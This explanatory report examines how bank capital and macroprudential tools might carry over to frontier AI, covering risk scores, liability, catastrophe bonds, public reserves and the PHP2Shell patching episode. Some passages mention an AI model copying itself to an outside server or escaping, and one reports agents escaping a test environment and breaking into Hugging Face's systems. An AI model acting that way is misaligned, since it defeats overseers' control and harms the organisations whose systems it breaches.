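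The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and on long or unfamiliar tasks. Mehta lists what the score should combine, including refusals of dangerous requests and restraint in using tools, but gives no equation for it.

An appendix applies the measures to an imaginary "Model X", using illustrative thresholds. The developer trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and lets about 400 researchers use it. The model can also write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's production systems. Its autonomy is 0.70, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 0.85, and its reach is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25. The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the rule uses the top of each range, so that a developer that discloses little gets a higher score. This gives 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10²⁵, and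 puts Model X in the top tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

Three groups have tested the model:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and an ARS of 0.62, because its safe behavior deteriorates on long tasks. The developer must therefore isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. The developer must also arrange independent testing before anyone reassesses the model's tier.

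### How the formulas behave

Because ECAR is a product, one small factor can make it small. If the developer isolated Model X from all other systems, the model's reach might be 0.01. On the central estimates, its ECAR would then be 2.1 × 10²⁴, about 4% of the top-tier threshold, even though the model would be as capable as before.

Mehta anticipates this problem and proposes that the coordinator recalculate ECAR whenever a model's reach changes, and apply a small minimum value of reach to any model above a certain level of capability. The paper does not set the minimum. At 0.05, Model X would score about 1 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold. Putting the model in the top tier would take a minimum of about 0.24, which is not small. A small minimum would therefore stop a locked-away model from counting as harmless, but would not by itself bring strict controls. That may be reasonable while the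 model stays locked away. But if someone steals the model, or it escapes, its reach jumps at once and the recalculated score comes too late.

Autonomy has no such floor, so a model that could explain how to make a pathogen but could not act on its own would have an ECAR near zero. The scheme would partly cover this case by immediately tightening controls on any model that crosses a declared danger threshold in an evaluation.

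Measuring autonomy and reach against the industry's leaders has a stranger result. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy range is halved and its ECAR falls from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Model X then drops out of the top tier although nothing about it has changed. Mehta considers this moving scale appropriate for rules about a whole industry. It seems to me a mistake unless the thresholds move too, because a bank's risk weights do not fall when another bank buys something riskier.

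The worked example also contains a small error. It attributes Model X's place in the top tier to the developer's incomplete disclosure of the tools the model can use, which widened the range for autonomy. But even if full disclosure had confirmed autonomy at exactly 0.70, the ECAR would have been 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.25, or 5.25 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. The uncertainty about reach matters more. The error barely weakens the proposal, but it shows how sensitive the tiers are to numbers that people have to estimate by judgement.

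The testing measure counts hours of work, regardless of what the testers find. A developer could reach 1,000 weighted hours without any outside testers if its own team did about 3,300 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. Mehta also says that the hours should reflect the testers' skill, but the formula has no term for it. The robustness score would probably be close to 1 for a model that behaved safely in 9,999 tasks out of 10,000, even if it tried to copy itself to an outside server in the remaining task.

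The most basic difference from bank capital is that these quantities have no common unit. A bank with capital of 55 that loses 20 has 35 left. Nobody can subtract 588 hours of testing from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or say how much harm either figure would cover. ECAR resembles risk-weighted assets, but the scheme has no equivalent of the capital a bank holds against them. Mehta's "buffers" are precautions that become stricter as the estimated risk rises. They should make accidents less likely, and isolating a model may limit how far an accident spreads, but they do not absorb losses.

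Such precautions can still be valuable, provided that developers don't manipulate the scores. Mehta regards manipulation as the most important way the scheme could fail. The suggested remedies follow the Basel Committee's response to banks that chose models that made their risks look smaller. Evaluators would use standard tables to rate autonomy and reach, developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could check the inputs.

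### A tier for the largest developers

Mehta would also designate some companies as Systemically Important AI Institutions, much like the list of globally important banks. A developer would qualify if its failure or compromise could damage the wider AI ecosystem because of its models' capabilities, its share of computing power, or the number of other systems that rely on it. Its requirements would depend on its total footprint as well as on each of its models.

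Regulating the company has advantages over regulating models one at a time, because a developer's security and management affect all its models, including those it has not yet built. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. But unlike the Basel Committee's list, the AI tier so far has no scoring method or set surcharges.

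The tier is one of six bank mechanisms for which Mehta proposes a counterpart:

| Bank mechanism | Proposed counterpart for AI | What exists already, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | Controls based on the three measures | No full equivalent |
| Surcharges for globally important banks | The tier for systemically important developers | The EU's designation of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
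| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when an index of capabilities rises quickly | Nothing |
| Public disclosure | Reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents | Some EU duties and voluntary company reports |
| Living wills, which are plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Some companies' earlier commitments to pause |
| Technical staff at central banks | A government unit with AI expertise | Units in the UK, the US and the EU |

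The most developed AI counterparts to bank rules are those for disclosure, designation and expertise. The counterparts to the two capital buffers, the parts of Basel III that deal most directly with unforeseen losses, are new and untested. Mehta also lists several limits of the analogy, including that AI has no equivalent of a central bank to step in when the buffers fail.

### Why a developer's liability has a ceiling

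A developer that harms other people may have to compensate them, but it cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could owe more than it can pay. Suppose a developer worth 50 runs a 1% risk this year of an accident that would cost others 1,000. It could halve the risk by spending 1 on a precaution. The precaution would save the public 5 on average (0.5% × 1,000), but it would save the developer only 0.25 (0.5% × 50), since 50 is the most it can lose. A developer that considered only its own money would not take the precaution.

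The ceiling matters for very large accidents. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company could cover losses on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion in damage, or COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Some developers might be unable to pay even a much smaller judgment. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which of them could survive a judgment of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft almost certainly could. Many of the startups probably could not, given their finances in mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, but a disaster might also have driven investors away. The leading startups have grown a lot since then, so fewer would be unable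 to pay today, though there is still a limit to what any developer could pay.

Insurance does not currently fill the gap. According to Trout, existing policies probably cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far, but almost all of them exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

A capital ratio like a bank's would be a poor measure of a developer's ability to pay damages. A startup that has raised most of its money by selling shares may have more equity relative to its assets than any bank. But it has spent much of that money on training models and paying staff. Trout points out that algorithms and brands are hard to sell in a bankruptcy and that employees can leave. So a developer that wanted to be able to pay damages would need to set money aside, which capital requirements do not make banks do.

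### A reserve based on revenue

Peter Chatwell, a former trader who now does research on explainable AI, proposed a reserve of this kind in an online post. Each developer would hold a percentage of its token revenue, the income it earns by charging for the units of text its models process. The percentage would depend on how capable the model is and how well outsiders can verify its behavior:

| Tier | Evidence of safety | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
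|---|---|---|
| Specialised model with a limited task | Mathematical proof that more than 80% of outputs meet set rules | 1–3% |
| General frontier model that has passed an audit | Standard evaluations, outside red-teaming and some proof | 5–10% |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | Little or no proof | 20–35% or more |

Chatwell offers these numbers only as an illustration. A developer with $10 billion of token revenue and a model in the top tier would hold a buffer of $2 billion to $3.5 billion. This would pay for many ordinary accidents, but a disaster like Katrina would cause damage at least 35 times the size of the buffer.

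Revenue is also a weak guide to possible harm. A developer would need no reserve for its most dangerous model if it gave the model away or kept it for its own researchers, because the model would earn no token revenue. Mehta's scheme, by contrast, is designed for internal models.

A reader of the post objected that banks must hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. The reader asked why AI companies should be regulated like banks when they do not lend to the rest of the economy. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that policymakers can control money, and that it is "probably the only stick they have to hand".

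I think the reader was right about what the reserve could absorb. The reply changes the reserve from a buffer into a penalty that developers can reduce by building models that are easier to verify. This may be a good reason to have one, but the two purposes conflict. A penalty works only if it hurts shareholders, and Admati and her colleagues argued that a bank's shareholders should accept a lower return when more equity makes their shares safer. If the same happened at AI developers, a reserve would be cheap to hold, so it would be a mild penalty. It would hurt a startup short of cash much more than a company like Alphabet.

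Trout doubts that the penalty would change much in any case. Trout's gut feeling is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, because they believe they are in a race whose winner will shape the future. This hunch seems plausible for companies whose investors already have far more than $20 billion at stake.

### Catastrophe bonds

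Alternatively, outside investors could put up the money in advance. Insurers already arrange this for hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. Investors' holdings of these and similar securities reached a record $136 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026). *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggested that such bonds could also spread the risks of AI.

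In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that a developer set up a separate legal entity to sell bonds to investors. The entity keeps the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money goes towards the damages and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bonds mature.

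The bonds would be a real buffer, because the money exists before the accident and should still be there if the developer goes bankrupt. But the amounts are small. Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that on top, which makes the coupon 10 to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, that $50 million would support bonds of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made the bonds compulsory or more companies joined, but even $5 billion is only 4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

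The 2% is a guess. If the true figure were 12%, the coupon would do little more than cover the investors' expected losses. Reti and Weil argue that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was larger than developers or regulators had assumed. But the bonds might also fail to sell because investors could not understand them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, are sceptical because developers know far more about their models than investors do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk at considerable expense. Such bonds are also an expensive form of cover, because investors must put up the full amount in advance. They provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

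To make the bonds also encourage safety, Reti and Weil would have developers pay a surcharge on the coupon if they scored badly on an independent index of safety practices. No such index exists yet. According to the author page at AI Frontiers, which published the article, Reti heads Exona Lab, a startup that works on measuring AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Trout also works for a company in the AI insurance business.

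The hardest part is defining the event that releases the money. The AI Frontiers article considers three kinds of trigger. The first is a court's award of damages, which would be accurate but slow. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, which would be fast but hard to define. The third is AI-related losses across the whole industry passing a set total, which would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame but weaken each developer's reason to be careful. A reader at AI Frontiers called the proposal "a little hand wavy" on this point, and asked what it would mean for an AI to control money held in the name of a person acting on its instructions.

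This objection is especially serious for unpredictable accidents. Unlike equity, a bond that pays when specified events occur gives no protection against events that nobody foresaw. The trigger based on court awards comes closest to equity, because courts can award damages for harms that the bond's designers never considered, but it would leave victims waiting for years.

Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to investors in large part because a disaster such as a hurricane in Florida has little effect on world stock markets. An AI disaster would probably bring down the shares of AI companies just as AI catastrophe bonds lost their value. Investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares, as Reti and Weil suggest, but that would make the bonds harder to sell to anyone who wants a simple investment.

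### Developers that cover one another

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not cover the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the remainder. Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it posed, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. Developers would have a reason to watch one another and to share safety techniques.

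Developers might also become careless if they expected competitors to pay. Friedman's simplest remedy is to make the responsible developer use up its own funds first. But this could bankrupt a developer that may have been doing valuable safety work, and less careful owners could buy what is left of it.

Shared liability absorbs losses, but it also exposes each company to the others' accidents. Suppose five developers can each pay 40. An accident that costs 120 takes everything the responsible developer has and 20 from each of the others, which survive. An accident that costs 250 bankrupts all five and still leaves the victims 50 short. Acemoglu and colleagues found this pattern in dense networks of banks. The calculation also probably overstates what developers could pay, because an accident that alarmed the public would reduce what every developer could raise from investors.

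Trout and colleagues prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the companies it insures. Members pay premiums in advance, so at least some of the money is there before an accident, as with a standing buffer. The mutual can also refuse to cover a member that ignores its safety standards. American nuclear operators have such a mutual, and they share responsibility for about $13 billion of accident damages beyond the first $500 million, which ordinary insurers cover.

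These arrangements work only if courts hold developers responsible. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) therefore proposed making frontier developers liable for certain catastrophes regardless of fault, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The limit makes the risk insurable, but someone else bears any losses above it.

### New international bodies

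The proposals for institutions are modeled on the bodies that coordinate bank regulation rather than on capital requirements. Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who then ran the developer Inflection AI, coined the term "technoprudentialism" for their approach. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) called for international bodies to identify and reduce AI's risks to global stability without stifling innovation, much as financial bodies try to do for the economy.

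They proposed a scientific panel to establish facts, an arms control arrangement centred on the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The board would look for weaknesses across the whole system and coordinate the response to AI crises. Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) adds that the board would work closely with large technology companies, which the document compares to systemically important banks.

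The board would in one respect be much stronger than the FSB, which mainly coordinates national authorities. If someone put an extremely dangerous model online, the board would have the authority to remove it or to order national authorities to do so. Few other powers in these proposals would apply after something had gone wrong. But removal would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and Bremmer and Suleyman admit that governments can do little to stop trained models from spreading.

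Macroprudential governance is more political than a companion paper, Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), suggests. *Technoprudentialism* describes it as operating largely above normal politics, but Mehta notes that US authorities made it easier in 2023 to designate firms other than banks as systemically important, and proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva argues for much narrower rules than Bremmer and Suleyman did. They wanted AI governance to cover every country and the whole supply chain, because a single gap could let a dangerous model through. Stauffacher in effect replies that most countries would never accept that. He would limit a binding agreement to loss of control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm.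 Countries would cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and decide everything else for themselves. In return for accepting the binding part, poorer countries would get help with computing power and access to open models.

The agreement would apply to systems whose training compute exceeded a threshold, set somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and that had also shown capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Mehta's Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, might be above or below the threshold. Stauffacher accepts that any fixed number will become a worse guide as training gets more efficient, and wants a scientific panel to review it regularly.

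Stauffacher models the proposal on the rules for globally important banks, but is wrong to claim that after 2008 the world agreed on shared standards only for those banks and left the rest to national governments. The Basel minimums apply to other international banks too, and none of them is binding until a country adopts it. The banking precedent therefore supports broader and looser rules than Stauffacher proposes. The case for a narrow treaty has to rest on other grounds, chiefly that rival governments might sign it.

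Neither proposal specifies how large a buffer should be or what it should consist of. Both would work mainly by preventing accidents and coordinating governments. Only the scientific panel has a clear counterpart today. The UN General Assembly established such a panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in Geneva in July 2026. Stauffacher hopes that governments will negotiate the binding agreement there.

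## Reserves held by governments and society

A bank's losses fall first on the bank, so regulators require the bank to hold the buffer. If someone uses an AI system to break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, and the developer's money can at best compensate them afterwards. Some researchers therefore want those who would bear the harm to hold reserves. A hospital might keep a generator, an extra technician and a recent copy of its records. These would help even if the AI's developer were bankrupt or unidentified.

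### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps, by changing what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation acts on the last three, taking the capability and its spread as given.

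Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails meant to trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The company can avoid the attack by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend against it by training staff to spot such emails and limiting who may open sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted earlier among the real ones can remedy some of the harm.

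The main argument for adaptation is that controls on developers will become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. In 2020 the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and thieves can steal the model itself.

Adaptation still requires some forecasting. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies a threat, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the result. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. Avoidance and defence depend heavily on identifying the right threat, since training staff to spot fake emails doesn't protect against a faulty software update. Remedies depend on it less, since a hospital's generator works whether a hacker or a storm cut the power. Of these measures,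 the generator is the closest to bank equity, although it covers only one type of loss.

### Resilience without agreed odds

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends a similar policy from a more sceptical view of AI. They expect AI to spread gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative. They also reject estimates of its probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

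They borrow a definition of resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm", and sort the measures that build it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on AI risks
- early warning systems, defences against known risks, and incentives for defenders to use AI
- competition, open models and several regulators rather than one

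They call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They accept that the fourth could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing it cautiously. Many of these measures build general strength rather than a reserve to draw on in an emergency. A free press, for example, may well help a country through a shock, but nobody can say how large a shock it would absorb.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside controls on AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly oppose nonproliferation, their term for efforts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that if many services depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

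### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer had found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and the Foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

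On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix became the Foundation's top security priority. Details began to leak on October 20, two days before the planned release, so the team published early. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

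According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. This is a fair claim about the working attacks, but a human developer had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier. The maintainers used AI to check and group reports, but people made every decision and worked on every patch. The defenders lost their lead before the fix was ready. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes Amazon's finding of an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the release.

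SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had used the PHP2Shell flaws, but that mass attacks had not appeared by late October. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asked whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks cannot settle this, because it could mean either that the danger was small or that the response worked. The same ambiguity makes it hard to judge bank buffers by the pandemic.

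### The outages of November 2026

A month later, several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, collected the explanations:

| Date | Organisation | Cause given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer | Microsoft denied one |
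| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network | None given |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware | None given |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update | None given |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency | Indirect, through PHP patches |

The link in the last row comes from Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, who said that some systems did not restart properly after staff patched the PHP flaws. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, in a separate incident.)

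The evidence that AI-driven patching causes large outages is thin. It consists of one official's account of one large outage, and some limited outages and delays that followed the PHP work elsewhere. Microsoft began installing its faulty fix months before the PHP alert. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and organisations cannot safely avoid it by patching slowly. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to work out which flaws security patches fix, so publishing a patch also helps attackers find systems that still lack it.

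An operator should install an update at once, without testing it first, if

chance of a break-in during testing × cost of a break-in > fall in the chance of an outage from testing × cost of an outage

Suppose three days of testing would reduce the chance that an update causes an outage from 5% to 1%, and a break-in would cost 20 times as much as an outage. Installing the update immediately is better if the chance of a break-in during those three days is above 0.2% (4% ÷ 20). If the operator has a manual fallback that makes an outage a quarter as costly, the threshold falls to 0.05%. Reserves against outages therefore also reduce the expected losses from responding quickly to attacks.

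### Five reserves and how to check them

Both episodes suggest what a public reserve might contain. Nobody has set standard amounts for these reserves, and the last column lists possible tests, none of which is currently required.

| Reserve | Shocks it covers | Who would probably pay | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare incident-response staff | Attacks and faults that experts can contain | Operators, and donors or governments for shared software | Call staff out without notice, for several incidents at once |
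| Tested backups and manual fallbacks | Loss of a service or its data, from almost any cause | Operators, with public money for hospitals | Switch off the main system and time the recovery |
| Alternative suppliers | Failure of one supplier | Customers, through higher running costs | Move real work to the second supplier for a day |
| Early access for defenders | Flaws that defenders can fix before attackers use them | AI developers and funders of security work | Record the time from report to fix, and how many systems install it |
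| Emergency powers | Shocks that need a fast collective response | Taxpayers, and anyone the orders restrict | Read the law and rehearse an order |

**Incident-response staff.** The PHP Foundation says its funding let several people work on the fix full time, and eventually around the clock. Such staff are easily overloaded. Between July and October the PHP team disclosed 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In November a flaw in Java, another very widely used language, also needed urgent patches. A reserve of staff can be smaller than it looks. If fifty companies each plan to call the same security contractor, most will have no help in a shared emergency, just as euro-area banks cannot all raise cash by selling assets at once.

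PHP is free, so companies can rely on it without paying for its upkeep. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation now wants those companies to fund its security work. More money might not have been enough in 2024, because the team also lacked a way to decide between imperfect fixes. It has since started moving towards majority decisions.

**Backups and fallbacks.** Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid. These are easy to neglect because they earn nothing in a year without a failure. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, attributes this neglect to how company boards judge returns on investment. Manual fallbacks also weaken as organisations automate, because staff forget how to do the work. Tests should therefore involve the people who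 would have to take over, not just confirm that written instructions exist. Backups cannot undo the theft of confidential data.

**Alternative suppliers.** A second supplier helps only if it does not share the first one's weakness. A company that rented servers from two providers gained little protection in October if both ran PHP. Microsoft's outage interrupted email and Teams messaging at the same time, so a firm that planned to use one as a backup for the other had neither. Checking this reserve requires finding out what the two suppliers have in common, which customers often cannot see.

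**Early access** gives defenders a reserve of time. PHP's maintainers had ten weeks between the first report of a working attack and the release, as well as early use of AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. But each additional defender who knows about a flaw could leak it. The PHP Foundation accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the agreed secrecy (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*).

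**Emergency powers.** Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build institutions, sources of information and legal authority before they need them, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. Their main reason is that building this capacity takes years. In August 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems, Mackenzie Arnold of their organisation called for mandatory incident reports and government response capabilities "in place before the next major incident" (LawAI, 2026).

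Narayanan and Kapoor are warier of such powers. In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they object to measures that act on anticipated harms, restrict companies that did not cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. A law passed in advance, with a time limit and court review, would largely meet the last objection. It would also be better than rules improvised in a crisis, when legislators have little time to debate limits.

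Inspectors could test most of these reserves one organisation at a time, but a government would also want to know how well the whole country could cope. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes first defining an outcome, such as resilience to a forecast shock, and the capacities likely to affect it, then designing ways to measure them. These measurements could reveal neglected regions or services. But they have the same weakness as risk weights, because a country could score well on the chosen indicators and still be unable to restart its grid.

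### Whether reserves can grow fast enough

Societies often adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and warn that AI may create problems, some of them irreversible, faster than institutions can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at the ordinary legislation, funding and coordination that resilience requires. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that still lack good defences.

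*AI as Normal Technology* argues that better tools for finding flaws tend to help defenders, but some security experts disagree. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. The PHP case supports both views, because AI gave defenders the first working attack but people still needed ten weeks to produce a safe fix.

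Public reserves might also encourage risky releases. If hospitals pay for their own protection, a developer that releases a dangerous model early gets the revenue while others pay for the defences. Expected bailouts encourage banks to take risks in much the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan, however, count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies.

They reply that restricting models gains just a few months, because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They add that society will need the defences anyway, and will be worse off without them if a breakthrough suddenly makes powerful models cheap to train. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects their view of AI but says their policies may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

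This is a strong argument for building reserves but a weaker one against delaying releases. PHP's maintainers needed less than three months to fix a flaw once they gave it priority, so a delay of a few months can greatly help defenders who use it. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society time to adapt. Staged release does not determine who pays for that adaptation, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided tools for defending PHP, but a hospital cannot plan around voluntary help, so the case for public reserves is stronger if developers have to contribute to the cost.

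## Indicators for when to tighten, in banking and in AI

Spare capital and emergency staff cost money every year, so a government might prefer to require more of them only when danger is growing. Bank authorities try to do this with the countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB). Their main signal for when to raise it compares a country's debt with its past trend. This signal has risen years before many banking crises, but it is little help in deciding when to release the buffer. The signals that researchers and developers have proposed for AI have much shorter track records, and the one OpenAI prefers leaves out a large part of what makes models capable.

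### The credit-to-GDP gap

Banking crises often follow borrowing booms. The Basel Committee's guide therefore starts with the debt of households and non-financial companies as a share of a year's national output (GDP). In many countries this ratio has risen for decades, so a high ratio alone means little. The guide uses the distance from the trend:

credit-to-GDP gap = (credit ÷ GDP) − long-run trend of (credit ÷ GDP)

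The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard way of drawing a smooth line through data. It picks the line that minimises

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The Hodrick-Prescott filter fits a trend line that balances staying close to the data against bending as little as possible. A larger λ gives a straighter line. Economists normally set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but the Basel Committee uses 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long (1,600 × 4⁴ is about 410,000). An authority can run the filter only on data up to the present.

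The guide gives a buffer of zero for a gap of 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets for a gap of 10 points or more. In between,

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000, private debt of 1,660 and a trend debt-to-GDP ratio of 160%. Its actual ratio is 166%, so the gap is 6 points and the guide gives a buffer of 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 500 would need another 6.25 of CET1.

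### How well the gap has predicted crises

The main evidence for the gap comes from Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, who compared possible indicators around more than 40 crises in 36 countries. The gap typically began to rise three or four years before a crisis, early enough for banks to build capital. For each indicator, they looked for the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms while still catching about two thirds of crises:

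| Indicator | Warning threshold | Crises it predicted | False alarms in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 10 points | 67% | 11% |
| Credit growth | 12% | 67% | 22% |
| Property prices above trend | 10% | 77% | 25% |
| GDP growth | 3.5% | 90% | 54% |

(The last column multiplies their ratio of noise to signal by the share of crises predicted.)

The gap was clearly the best of these, but many of its warnings would be false because crises are rare. If a country has a crisis every 20 to 25 years, the three years before each crisis make up about 14% of all years. Even if the gap stayed above 10 points for two thirds of those three-year periods, only about half of its warnings would come before a crisis. With one crisis every 43 years, about a third would.

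False alarms are tolerable because they cost little. The Basel Committee estimates that 2.5 percentage points of extra capital cost about 0.2% of output a year, far less than the expected cost of even a small chance of a severe crisis. The credit-to-GDP gap's more serious weakness is that it misses a third of crises, and a country that relied on it alone would enter those crises with no countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB).

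Predicting a crisis is also different from deciding how much capital banks need to withstand it. *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (Wezel, 2019) found that, in a sample of EU countries, the credit-to-GDP gap was not always the best guide to how much capital would cover unexpectedly large loan losses.

### Revised trends and recessions

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl, two Federal Reserve economists, showed in 2011 that later estimates of the US gap often differed from the original ones by as much as the gap itself. This was mainly because the estimated trend changed, not because of errors in the data. When credit rises quickly, the filter cannot separate a boom from the start of a lasting change. If credit keeps rising for years, the filter later counts part of the original rise as trend. In the example, a later estimate might put the trend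 at 163% instead of 160%. The gap would then have been 3 points, and the guide would have given a buffer of 0.31%, a quarter of the original figure.

This is a good reason to distrust any single reading, but it is a weaker reason to doubt the gap's record as a warning. Drehmann and his co-authors tested the gap using a trend calculated only from earlier data, as an authority would have to, so their results already include the errors that come from not knowing the future.

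Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina raised a different problem in the same year. They found that the gap tends to be high when GDP growth is low, so an authority that followed it mechanically would often raise capital requirements in a slump. Suppose GDP in the example falls by 3%, to 970, while debt stays at 1,660. The fall in GDP alone raises the ratio to 171%. With the trend still at 160%, the gap reaches 11 points and the buffer under the guide doubles to 2.5%.

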